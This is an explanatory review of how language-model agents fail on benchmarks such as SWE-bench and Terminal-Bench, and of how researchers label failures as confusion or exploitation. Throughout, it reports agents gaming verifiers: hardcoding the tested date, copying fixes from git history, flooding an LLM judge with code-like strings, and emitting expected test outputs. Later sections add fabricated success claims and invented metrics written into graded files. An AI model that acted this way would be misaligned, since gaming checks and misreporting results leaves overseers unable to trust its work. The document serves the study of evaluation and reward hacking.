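# Why language-model agents fail: confusion, exploitation and what the record says about how hard they optimize

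## Agents, trajectories and two kinds of failure

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (a system trained to continue text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude) chooses actions, other software carries them out, and the results go back to the model for its next choice. People use agents to repair software, run commands on servers, fill in web forms and operate desktop programs. Researchers measure them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check at the end of each. Agents fail many of these tasks, and because every attempt leaves a written record, researchers have been able to read the failed attempts and sort them by cause. Many of the causes are ordinary mistakes, such as a misread instruction or a forgotten requirement. In other runs, the agent pursued the score instead of doing the task. One question in AI safety is how hard current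 agents optimize, meaning how strongly they favour whatever action scores highest. How often each kind of failure happens is evidence on that question.

### The loop and the software around it

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop, which *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) treats as the most basic piece of agent infrastructure. In each round, the software sends the model a prompt, the model proposes an action, and the software executes it and adds the result to the next prompt.

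The usual formal version comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At step $t$ the agent has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, where each $o$ is an observation (a file's contents, an error message, a screenshot) and each $a$ is an action. The model serves as a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, which gives each possible next action a probability based on that context. *ReAct* itself added the space of language, $L$, to the set of actions $A$, making it $A \cup L$. An action from $L$ is called a "thought". It changes nothing outside the agent and returns no observation, but it is added to the context, where later steps can use it.

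Mistakes persist in the same way. In one of the ReAct examples, from a text-based household game, an agent doesn't register that a sink basin lacks the pepper shaker it wants, and keeps taking actions with no basis in what it has observed. Long tasks make this worse. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and any mistake makes the task fail, it gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time. Real agents can recover from mistakes, so this calculation is only an illustration. But *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent evaluation, finds that failures compound nonlinearly with task length.

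The software around the model is the *scaffold*. Many sources call it a "harness", a term used loosely. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, lists four necessary parts: the loop, an interface to tools, some management of what enters and leaves the model's context, and at least one control that doesn't depend on the model following instructions. A simple example is Terminus 2, the reference agent for one of the benchmarks below. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes it as a ReAct-style loop that sends keystrokes to a terminal session. An *evaluation* harness is separate software that assigns the tasks and collects the scores.

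A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, including its reasoning, actions and results. A *verifier*, or grader, is the tests, script or judge that decides whether the attempt passes. Most verifiers check only the state of the world when the agent stops. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Anthropic generally recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers didn't foresee. But an agent that reaches an acceptable end state by a bad route also passes, and only someone who reads the trajectory will notice.

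### The benchmarks that recur

*Repository repair.* *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has 2,294 tasks from real GitHub issues in 12 Python projects. The agent gets the issue and the codebase and writes a patch. The verifier runs the project's tests, including at least one that failed before the human fix and passed after it. OpenAI released a 500-task subset, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024. It abandoned the subset in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) because it was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had been trained on the material. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 longer problems from 41 repositories, with reference solutions that average 107 lines across four files.

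Terminal-Bench covers jobs at a command line, such as compiling code or configuring a system. Version 2.0 has 89 hand-made tasks. Each contains an instruction, an isolated software environment, a test suite and a working solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sets 812 web tasks on self-hosted versions of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. Programs check the agent's answer, the page or the underlying database. Some later studies use WebArena-Lite, a subset of 165 tasks, because many of the original tasks can't be performed, according to *WebATLAS* (2025).

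*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 369 desktop tasks in a real operating system. The agent sees the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard until it declares the task done or infeasible, or runs out of steps. A script specific to the task then checks the resulting files and settings.

### One task, failed in different ways

In an invented task, an agent has to fix a small date library that rejects 29 February 2024 as invalid. A user has filed an issue that quotes this date. The verifier is a test, hidden from the agent, that gives the library the same date and checks the result.

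The repository contains an old copy of the parsing code next to the live one. One agent searches for the function name, opens the old copy and corrects the leap-year rule there. It writes a quick check that also imports the old copy, sees the right output and stops. The test fails because the agent wrongly believed it had fixed the live code. This is *confusion*, in which an agent tries to do the intended task but fails through a wrong belief, a forgotten requirement, lost state or poor checking.

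Another agent opens the right file but can't find the fault. It reasons that the test probably uses the date from the issue, and adds a line that returns the right answer for 29 February 2024 but for no other leap day. The test passes, but the library is still broken. This is *exploitation*, which means pursuing the score by an unintended or forbidden route. Many sources call it "reward hacking" or "cheating". Because the verifier accepted the run, it is a successful exploit and also an *unearned pass*, a pass without the intended work. If the test had also checked 29 February 2028, the run would have failed, and the special case would have been an unsuccessful exploit attempt.

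A run can also fail when the agent did nothing wrong. Suppose the agent corrects the leap-year rule in the right file, but the test also requires an error message whose wording the issue never mentions. The run fails because of a fault in the task. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The audit found tests that enforce details absent from the prompt, prompts that leave out requirements the hidden tests enforce, prompts that point towards the wrong behaviour, and tests that check too little. Similar problems existed in 2022, when Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct. They hand-sorted a sample of its failures on a question-answering dataset, and 29% were right answers that didn't match the label precisely.

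When tests check too little, an agent can pass without meeting the task's requirements and without trying to cheat. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes these unearned passes from reward hacking. In one case, an agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file, although the rubric required an existing one. The verifier accepted the work, which the paper classifies as an unearned pass caused by a weak verifier.

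A faulty grader can even reverse the usual signs of failure. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, where the instructions told agents to reach a stated score but the grading required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them. In Anthropic's other example, a flight-booking task, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result, but the evaluation as written marked this as a failure. The agent took an unintended route, but it's hard to call that pursuit of the score.

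A benchmark can have both broken tasks and agents that exploit it, as SWE-bench Pro did. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

### Why the difference matters

Every practical verifier accepts some wrong outputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) divides the accepted outputs into a genuine set $G$ and a hacked set $H$. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check supplies the training signal.) The pass rate is $p = p_G + p_H$, and the hacked share of passes is $q = p_H / p$. If probability moves from $G$ to $H$ while $p$ stays fixed, the reward doesn't change, so selecting on reward alone doesn't favor genuine outputs over hacked ones.

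A confused agent lands in $H$ by luck. If one in a hundred of the wrong patches it might write would pass the tests, 200 wrong patches produce about two unearned passes, because its mistakes are unrelated to where the tests are weak. An agent that looks for the gap can hit it every time. Halving the number of gaps halves the confused agent's unearned passes, but may not reduce the other agent's at all if one findable gap remains. A verifier used against a strong optimizer should therefore be judged by its worst hole rather than by its average quality, which is the right measure for confusion. Defending a computer system against an attacker poses the same problem, though the agent isn't malicious.

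People who build verifiers for capable agents already guard against exploitation as well as honest mistakes. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) treats all agent-written code as potentially adversarial. Its verifier rebuilds the program from source and runs it as a user who can't write the reward file or read the expected outputs, then kills the agent's processes before computing the reward. Some tasks also use altered versions of public tests, so that memorized answers don't help. During development, the team tested its own verifiers with submissions designed to earn reward without doing the work.

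Honest mistakes are only approximately random with respect to the verifier's weaknesses, though. A hurried agent and a hurried test writer both tend to cover the example in the issue and miss the edge cases, so an honest but incomplete fix will pass a weak test more often than chance would suggest.

A confused agent can behave consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits model error into bias, which it interprets as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, and variance, which it compares to industrial accidents. This is close to the contrast between exploitation and confusion, but consistency doesn't determine which of the two occurred. An agent that opens the old copy of the date parser in every run is confused, even though its error is consistent. If an agent special-cases the test in one run out of twenty, it has exploited the verifier in that run.

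### Optimization in training and search within a run

*Optimization pressure* is how strongly a process selects for the highest-scoring actions or policies. It can act on an agent in two quite different places.

One is training, where reinforcement learning runs the model on many tasks and adjusts its weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. If a behaviour earns reward by exploiting a gap in the verifier, training strengthens it, even if no individual run contains a plan to cheat. *Gaia2* (2026) reports a clear case, in which an agent was trained with the paper's own verifier, which relied partly on a language model as judge. The agent learned to put strings resembling increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the judge and produced false passes. Adding a style check fixed the problem.

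The kind of error a verifier makes matters because training can only reinforce an error that recurs. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) therefore starts from an exact true reward and degrades it in systematic ways instead of adding random noise. Earlier claims that training tolerates a noisy verifier held up only under certain conditions on how fine-grained the reward was and how robust the optimizer was. The model's ability matters too. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites earlier work by Pan and colleagues in which more capable policies exploited a misspecified reward more, sometimes with a sudden jump in exploitation.

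The other place is search within a single run. The weights stay fixed, but the scaffold calls the model again and again, keeps state, and bases later queries on earlier answers, as *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes it. An agent that edits, runs the tests, reads the output and edits again is searching, and the search may turn up an exploit that training never rewarded. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by examining the git history left over from earlier trials. (Whether Claude found that on the spot or brought the habit from training, the anecdote doesn't settle.)

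The distinction affects what we can infer from an exploit. If an agent writes a special case in its first edit, without attempting an honest fix, that fits a habit from training, whereas the same line after ten failed repairs looks more like search. Training can also move the boundary. The scaffolds paper reports training models to reproduce in their own reasoning what a scaffold previously made them do, with success depending on the model's size, the number of reasoning steps allowed and the complexity of the strategy.

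Evaluators can unintentionally add selection of their own. If each run has a 1% chance of an accidental, unearned pass and an evaluator keeps the best of 100 independent runs, the chance that at least one of them is an unearned pass is about 63%. In *AgentAtlas*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) warn that public leaderboard scores often reflect retries and best-of-several protocols as well as the underlying model.

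### What share, and what follows from it

So what share of agents' failures looks like exploitation, and what does that share say about how hard they optimize?

The first half depends on what one counts. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long software tasks, reports exploit attempts in 13.8% of all runs, including those that passed. A successful exploit turns a failure into a pass, so a study that collects only failed runs will miss it. It also depends on which labels are available. Mazaheri and Mazaheri adopt nine categories for failed trajectories, ranging from goal misinterpretation to contaminated memory, but none for gaming the verifier.

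It is harder to tell how strongly agents optimize from the share of failures that are exploits. A low share might mean that current agents optimize weakly, but it could also mean that the verifiers had few gaps within reach, that solving the task honestly was easier, or that training had penalized the exploits people could see. A high share doesn't necessarily mean that agents optimize strongly, since an agent needs very little search to find an obvious gap.

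## How a failed run gets its label

To report what share of an agent's failures were exploitation, researchers must choose which runs to collect, have a person or a model read them, and apply a rule for labelling each one. Careful studies also have a second reader label some of the runs to check whether the two readers agree. Studies make these choices differently, so two of them can report very different shares for the same behaviour.

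### Choosing and reading the runs

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, hand-labelled 170 failed runs. Of these, 39 came from τ-bench, where an agent handles retail requests from a simulated customer, and 44 from Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks. Another 42 came from Flash, which diagnoses incidents in cloud services, and 45 from earlier collections of failed runs. Any percentage pooled over all 170 runs depends partly on how many came from each source, because the causes of failure differ between sources. Missing information from the user accounts for 33.3% of the τ-bench failures and none of the Magentic-One failures. Safety policies or access restrictions that blocked the agent account for 20.5% of the failures on Magentic-One and none on τ-bench.

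Researchers then discard some runs. *SWE-Marathon* began its failure analysis with 746 failed runs. It removed 141 in which the software crashed before the agent did anything, and 79 whose records didn't support a confident label. Exploitation made up 15.4% of the remaining 526 runs, but would have been 10.9% of the original 746. Dropping the crashes is reasonable, but the unclear runs might include a well-hidden exploit, so dropping them is riskier.

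Reading runs is slow. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per run, or 62.5 hours to read all 170 once. Having three people read every run would have taken nearly 190 hours. These runs were short, with a median of 36 steps or fewer in every source. SWE-Marathon has 1,300 runs with a median of 2,347 steps, and its failure analysis used a model, GPT-5.5, as the reader.

However, models make many mistakes when they label failed runs. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, asked several models to attribute failures directly from the trajectory. The best, GPT-5.1 from late 2025, was right 18.15% of the time. The paper's own tool converts the trajectory into a graph of steps and then checks for each type of failure separately. On runs from hand-built agent systems, it still identified the step people had marked in only 22% to 34% of cases, depending on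 the model. Newer models may well do better, but these results are a reason to check a model's labels against human ones.

The list of labels can also influence which one a reader chooses. Mazaheri and Mazaheri gave eight models the same items with and without a list of permitted labels. Without the list, the models wrote a free-form diagnosis, which software matched to the closest label. Agreement with the intended labels could change substantially between the two formats. But one model had generated all the items, and no person had validated even a subset, so the experiment illustrates the risk without measuring its size.

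### MAST: several labels for one run

Much of the later work builds on MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It has 14 failure modes in three groups:

- *System design*: for example, an agent disobeys the task specification, repeats steps, loses the conversation history or doesn't know when to stop.
- *Misalignment between agents*: an agent fails to ask for clarification, drifts off the task, withholds information, ignores another agent's input or acts against its own stated reasoning.
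- *Task verification*: an agent stops too early, or checks its result badly or not at all.

Three annotators independently labelled 15 runs to test the definitions, and a model judge then made it possible to label many more. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, put the basis of the taxonomy at more than 1,600 runs from seven agent frameworks. (Cemri is one of that article's authors.)

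A run can have several MAST modes. Sebin and colleagues applied the taxonomy to 310 runs on ITBench, where an agent investigates outages in computer systems. Failed runs averaged 2.6 modes for Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 for Kimi-K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. With this many labels per run, the share of runs that have a given mode is very different from that mode's share of all labels. For example, if 100 failed runs have five labels each and 15 of those runs contain one exploit, exploitation occurs in 15% of the failures but accounts for only 3% of the labels.

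A mode can also be present without causing the failure. Step repetition appeared in more than 90% of Kimi-K2's *successful* ITBench runs. This makes sense for the job, because an agent may need to query the same metric several times to see whether a service is recovering. Comparing failed runs with successful ones is more informative than counting modes in the failures alone. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) made this comparison for the same three models and found the largest gap for incorrect verification:

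| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

This is still a correlation. Harder tasks could cause both more failures and worse checking, and a judge that is told a run failed may be more likely to label its checking inadequate.

MAST also reflects the systems it came from, in which agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each keep a private context, and compared their failure modes with MAST's. Three MAST modes had no counterpart among these agents: step repetition, lost conversation history and conversation reset. The paper also found modes that MAST lacks, such as when one agent has a useful capability that the others never discover.

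The bigger limitation for studying exploitation is that none of MAST's 14 modes covers gaming the verifier. An annotator who found an exploit would have to file it under another mode, probably disobeying the task specification. So if a study uses only MAST's modes and reports no exploitation, we can't infer anything about how often it happened.

### AgentRx: one label at the critical step

Barke and colleagues gave each failed run a single label. Their annotators first marked every failure in the run, including those the agent later recovered from, and recorded the step, a short description and a reason. Then they chose the *critical failure*, which is the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent doesn't recover. The category of that step becomes the run's label. In the 44 Magentic-One runs, the annotators marked 295 failures, 44 of which determined the labels.

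Annotators developed the categories from the runs. They wrote descriptions, merged similar ones, and continued until new runs produced no new kinds of failure. They then froze the list and applied it to the 45 runs from earlier collections to test whether it worked outside the three settings used to develop it.

AgentRx's final list has nine categories. Five describe mistakes by the agent: it departs from its instructions or plan, invents or drops information, makes an invalid tool call, misreads a tool's output, or misunderstands the user's goal. The other four are missing information from the user, a request that no tool supports, a block by guardrails, and a system failure. Misread tool output is the most common, at 52 of the 170 runs according to the paper's percentages. On τ-bench, the last four categories cover 41% of the failures, and many of those may not be the agent's fault. Like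 MAST, AgentRx has no category for gaming the verifier.

Category lists can also change when other researchers borrow them. Mazaheri and Mazaheri describe their nine categories as AgentRx's with minor changes in terminology, but they also add looping and contaminated memory and leave out system failures and guardrail blocks.

Researchers disagree about which step should determine the label. According to Bi and colleagues, an earlier dataset called Who&When typically marks the first step where a potential mistake appears. Barke and colleagues relabelled some of its runs and found one in which the agents recovered from the marked mistake by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-browsing one. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. Bi and colleagues use yet another rule, defining the decisive error as the failure whose later effects best explain the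 bad outcome.

To apply either of the last two rules, the annotator has to judge what would have happened otherwise, which the trajectory doesn't show. Restarting the agent from the disputed step would test this more directly. Bi and colleagues instead took successful runs and inserted errors that made them fail. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but the inserted errors may not resemble the ones agents make on their own.

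### What agreement between annotators shows

To test whether labels depend on who assigns them, researchers have several people label the same runs. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $p_e$ is the rate we would expect if each person assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

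For AgentRx, Barke and colleagues had three annotators label 30 runs. The kappas for the three pairs were 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90, and the paper gives the mean as 0.89. Cemri and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.88 on their 15 runs. Both samples are small, and AgentRx's runs all came from the settings that shaped its categories. The high agreement shows that trained annotators can apply the definitions consistently, but annotators who follow the same rule can still agree on a step that didn't cause the failure.

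Judging whether a pass was earned looks harder. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, from Scale AI, two authors independently labelled 39 passing runs as legitimate or unearned. They agreed on 34 (87.2%), but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25. These figures fit only one split, in which both authors called 33 runs unearned and one legitimate, and disagreed about five. Because they called nearly every run unearned, chance alone would produce about 83% agreement, only slightly less than they reached.

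The authors also used three labels, separating exploitation from other unearned passes. They agreed less often, on 31 runs (79.5%), but kappa rose to 0.54 because the labels were more evenly spread. An agreement percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common each label was.

In every disagreement, the same author was harsher. Of the 39 runs in the split above, that author called 38 (97%) unearned and the other called 33 (85%). More runs wouldn't remove this difference, because the two were applying different thresholds. Scale AI's model judges matched the human label on all 31 runs where the authors agreed. That is encouraging for clear cases, but the contested runs had no agreed human label to compare against.

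### Four rules for exploitation

Organisations also set different thresholds for cheating. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counted a model as cheating when it improved its score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating when it is out of scope or explicitly disallowed and reaches a goal by a shortcut the task shouldn't permit. AISI's use of the label doesn't necessarily imply that the model meant to deceive.

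Scale AI requires more evidence before it labels a run a "violation". The trajectory must contain direct evidence of a mechanism (a concrete bypass, manipulation or misrepresentation), intent (the agent knowingly chose it) and grade relevance (it affected the reward, or was meant to). If evidence for any of the three is missing, the pass can still count as unearned, but not as exploitation.

SWE-Marathon uses a *priority cascade* to label failed runs. A model judge first picks one of 14 starting categories, which are not MAST's 14 modes, and separately records warning signs such as cheating or early termination. Fixed rules then assign one final label. Any sign of cheating makes the label "reward hacking", whatever else went wrong. The next labels, in order of priority, are poor self-verification, implementation failure, premature termination and timeout.

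| Rule | What counts as exploitation | Evidence of intent | Main effect on the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Raising the score through environment bugs or disallowed strategies | Not in the definition | Includes forbidden methods as well as technical exploits |
| AISI | Taking an out-of-scope or forbidden shortcut | Deceptive intent not implied | Can include shortcuts that no written rule mentions |
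| Scale AI | A bypass, manipulation or misrepresentation that is relevant to the grade | Required, unless the act is inherently deceptive | Leaves out unearned passes with ambiguous evidence |
| SWE-Marathon | Any concrete sign of gaming the verifier in a failed run | Not in the definition | Exploitation replaces every other label |

Suppose an agent searches a project's git history for the origin of a bug, finds the official fix and submits something very similar. AISI's definition could cover this even if the instructions never mentioned the history. Under METR's definition, the label would depend on whether the task disallowed the search or the exposed fix counts as a bug in the environment. Scale AI's judges would need evidence that the agent knowingly used the fix as a shortcut. To help them, software first flags suspicious commands and compares their output with the submission. One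 model then gives a verdict, a second tries to overturn it, and if they disagree, a third decides. This process changed 7.9% of cases.

Evidence of intent usually has to come from the agent's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, and that text may not mention the exploit. CyberScoop quotes AISI's finding that models often didn't reason about cheating in their chain of thought. A label that requires intent will therefore miss some deliberate exploits, while one based on actions alone will include some accidents, which aren't evidence of strong optimization.

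The rules also have to define when an exploit attempt begins. In a separate audit of all its runs, SWE-Marathon's judge gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 marks the first step towards an exploit, such as probing the verifier or opening a solution file, and 0.85 marks a deliberate bypass in the submitted work. The benchmark's 13.8% figure for exploit attempts uses the lower threshold, and the share falls to 10.2% at the higher one.

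### A stuck agent that games the test

One SWE-Marathon run shows how much the choice of rule matters. An agent running GPT-5.5 had to build a C compiler in Rust and could see some of the tests. After about 513 steps, it stopped trying to implement the language features that one group of tests required and instead began writing code to produce the expected outputs for those tests directly. The verifier's anti-cheating scan caught this and gave the run a score of zero.

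An earliest-error rule would label the run by the first thing that went wrong with the compiler, long before step 513. If that was an ordinary programming mistake, the run counts as confusion. Under SWE-Marathon's cascade, the run counts as exploitation because the later cheating signal overrides the earlier error. Under AgentRx's rule, the label is unclear because it depends on whether the agent could still have built a working compiler at step 512. If it could, abandoning the attempt was the critical failure. Otherwise, the critical failure came earlier.

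The label "confusion" omits what the agent did once it was stuck, and "exploitation" omits the hundreds of steps it had already spent on the task. Both labels also omit the order of events, which helps to distinguish a trained habit from search within the run. A study could preserve that order by recording the step numbers of the first serious error and the first exploit attempt.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

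Even with perfect labels, the result depends on which runs go in the denominator. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs. It passes 300 honestly, fails 600 honestly and attempts an exploit in the other 100. The number of exploits that show up among failures or passes then depends on the verifier:

| | Verifier blocks every exploit | Verifier accepts every exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 700 | 600 |
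| Exploitation as a share of failures | 100/700 = 14.3% | 0/600 = 0% |
| Passing runs | 300 | 400 |
| Exploitation as a share of passes | 0/300 = 0% | 100/400 = 25% |
| Exploit attempts as a share of all runs | 10% | 10% |

The agent behaves identically in both columns, but a study of failed runs would find substantial exploitation with the strict verifier and none with the lenient one. A study of passing runs would find the reverse. If the verifier accepts half the exploits, they make up 50 of 650 failures (7.7%) and 50 of 350 passes (14.3%). In all three cases, exploits make up 10% of all runs.

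The headline success rate also depends on how cheating attempts are counted. METR normally counts them as failures, which would give this agent a success rate of 30%. Counting the accepted exploits as successes gives 40%, and discarding all 100 attempts gives 300 out of 900, or 33.3%. When METR tried all three treatments on GPT-5.6 Sol, its estimate of how long a task the model could complete ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours.

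Scale AI compares models only on tasks that all of them passed, to keep the tasks the same, but this can understate how much exploitation has fallen. Suppose an older model passes 400 tasks, 100 of them only by exploiting the lenient verifier. A newer model stops exploiting the verifier but can't solve those 100 tasks honestly, so it passes 300. The comparison then excludes the 100 tasks on which exploitation stopped.

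## Annotated failures of terminal and code-repair agents

People who read the failed runs of terminal and code-repair agents find mostly ordinary mistakes. The most detailed study, *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), gathered 1,794 runs on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, and 1,184 of those runs failed. The runs combined seven models with three scaffolds: MiniSWE, which has a very simple interface; OpenHands, a platform with many tools; and Terminus 2. Pass rates ranged from 19% to 45% across combinations.

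For each failed run, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited evidence for them. Two people then reviewed the whole run independently and settled the final labels. Their agreement on root causes was high (kappa 0.83), but both saw the same draft, which may have biased them towards the same answer.

### False premises and forgotten requirements

The annotators first located the decisive error, the one that determined the failure in hindsight. Then they asked what had triggered it.

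| Category | Trigger of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | False premise: acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| | Specification neglect: ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misreading a command's output | 4.4% |
| | Carrying on despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acting before making basic checks | 3.7% |
| Competence (32.8%) | Missing knowledge of a field, tool or API | 24.0% |
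| | Choosing a reasonable plan but executing it badly | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | A blocker outside the agent's control | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

An error is *epistemic* if the agent already had access to the information it needed to avoid the error. In one false-premise case, an agent running Gemini had to create a shared directory at `/srv/shared`. It tried `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". This means only that the program is missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and eventually built the directory inside its home folder instead. It set up the access rules there, checked them, and reported that it had finished.

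The record contained good evidence against the agent's assumption. At step 2, the agent ran a command that creates `/srv/shared` and then, only if that succeeds, calls `sudo` to add a group. The error came from `sudo`, so the directory must have existed by then. The agent's last check also listed the owner of its new directory as "root", the administrator account, so the agent was probably running as the administrator all along.

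The table has no separate row for misread instructions. Specification neglect covers requirements that the agent dropped, but the false-premise row also includes some misreadings, because a false premise can be about the task. Together, the two rows cover 45.6% of the failures. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) uses finer categories. Its reviewers labelled 263 failures by the earliest mistake that the evidence supported. They separated agents that never found the relevant code from agents that left out a behaviour they had been told about. Another label covers working logic that the real program never calls, much like the leap-year fix in the old copy of the date library.

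The mix of causes also depends on the scaffold. With Claude Sonnet 4, epistemic errors caused 57% of failures under OpenHands but 80% under Terminus 2. Epistemic errors were still the largest category in all 21 combinations of model and scaffold, and caused at least 44% of failures in each.

These figures leave out runs that timed out. Zhao and colleagues started from 5,040 possible runs, lost 1,197 that ended abnormally or never finished, and kept only tasks with nearly complete results across all 21 combinations. The missing runs could matter a lot. In *Pairing Matters* (2026), a study of lightweight coding agents, the largest category of failure was loops without progress or runs that exhausted their budget, with 386 of 1,100 failures (35.1%). Wrong or incomplete fixes made up 32.9%.

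### When the run is lost

Zhao and colleagues also recorded three points in each failed run:

- $t_{\text{err}}$ is the step with the decisive error.
- $t_{\text{lock}}$, or lock-in, is the step after which the agent never gets back on a correct path.
- $t_{\text{obs}}$ is the first step with a visible sign that something has gone wrong.

The median decisive error came at step 7, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. Half of the runs had locked in by about step 12. The median first visible sign of a problem came near step 16, so a typical failing agent worked for around nine steps after its decisive error before the problem showed.

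The median gap between error and lock-in within a run was only one step, even though these medians are about five steps apart. Lock-in was immediate in 39.1% of the runs, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. Lock-in describes only what happened, so an agent that never recovered from step 12 might have done so on another attempt or with a hint.

One run with GPT-5 and Terminus 2 shows how an error can stay hidden. The agent had to build a website inside a Git repository, a project folder in which the program Git tracks changes.

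1. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository's `.git` folder and move to the directory containing it. The command printed nothing. The agent took this as success, but it was still in the starting directory, `/app`.
2. At step 6, it ran two more Git commands to set up a branch, and the record again shows no output. The annotators placed lock-in here, because the agent never questioned its location afterwards.
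3. From step 7 to step 22, it wrote every page of the site in `/app` without a single error message.
4. At step 23, it tried to add the finished files to the repository, and Git replied that this was not a repository.

The search at step 2 probably found nothing. The command would then have fallen back to the directory the agent was already in, which produces no error. The lack of output at step 6 is harder to explain, since Git normally prints an error when those commands run outside a repository. The agent could have found the mistake at any point by printing the current directory. This is a clear case of confusion, because building the site in the wrong place couldn't have helped the agent's score.

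To test whether a monitor could catch such failures in time, Zhao and colleagues showed another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the beginnings of 600 runs and asked whether each had already locked in, without revealing the outcome. When it flagged a run, it was right 82% of the time. But it found only 18.2% of the locked-in runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the core requirements. Adding the requirements raised detection of specification neglect from 3% to 22%. The monitor flagged at most 8.7% of failures before lock-in.

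Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a similar pattern in teams of agents. They studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. The fault that led to the failure entered, at the median, 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A Claude model did all of this annotation, and no person finalized the labels, so the percentages are less reliable than Zhao and colleagues'.

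### What agents do after lock-in, and fabricated success

Only 18% of the failing agents in the Terminal-Bench study stopped soon after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues classified each run by the behaviour that took up most of its remaining steps.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
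| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success on fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

The last row understates how common fabrication is, because it includes only runs in which fabrication was the main behaviour. Agents fabricated success at some point in 26% of the failed runs, or about 308 of them. In 84% of these runs the fabrication began at or after lock-in, and the median onset was the lock-in step itself. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a response to an unrecoverable failure, not a cause of it.

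The order of events is informative, but it doesn't fully support this causal claim. Lock-in is the point after which no correct recovery appears. An agent that gives up on a solvable task and starts inventing results makes no further recovery, so an annotator would tend to put lock-in at that step. We would expect the two medians to match in that case too. Restarting agents from just before the fabrication would show how many could still have finished honestly.

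Is fabricated success confusion or exploitation? It depends on what the agent fabricates and who checks it. Take an agent that has to train a model, measure its accuracy and save the result to a file:

- It runs a test script that prints nothing, assumes that silence means success, and says that the task is complete. The evidence is empty but the agent seems to believe it, so this is confusion.
- It says in its closing message that accuracy reached 92%, although it never measured this. The claim is false, but on Terminal-Bench it can't raise the score, because the verifier checks only the final state of the environment.
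- It writes "92%" into the file that the tests will open. Now the invented number might earn a pass, so this is an exploit attempt.

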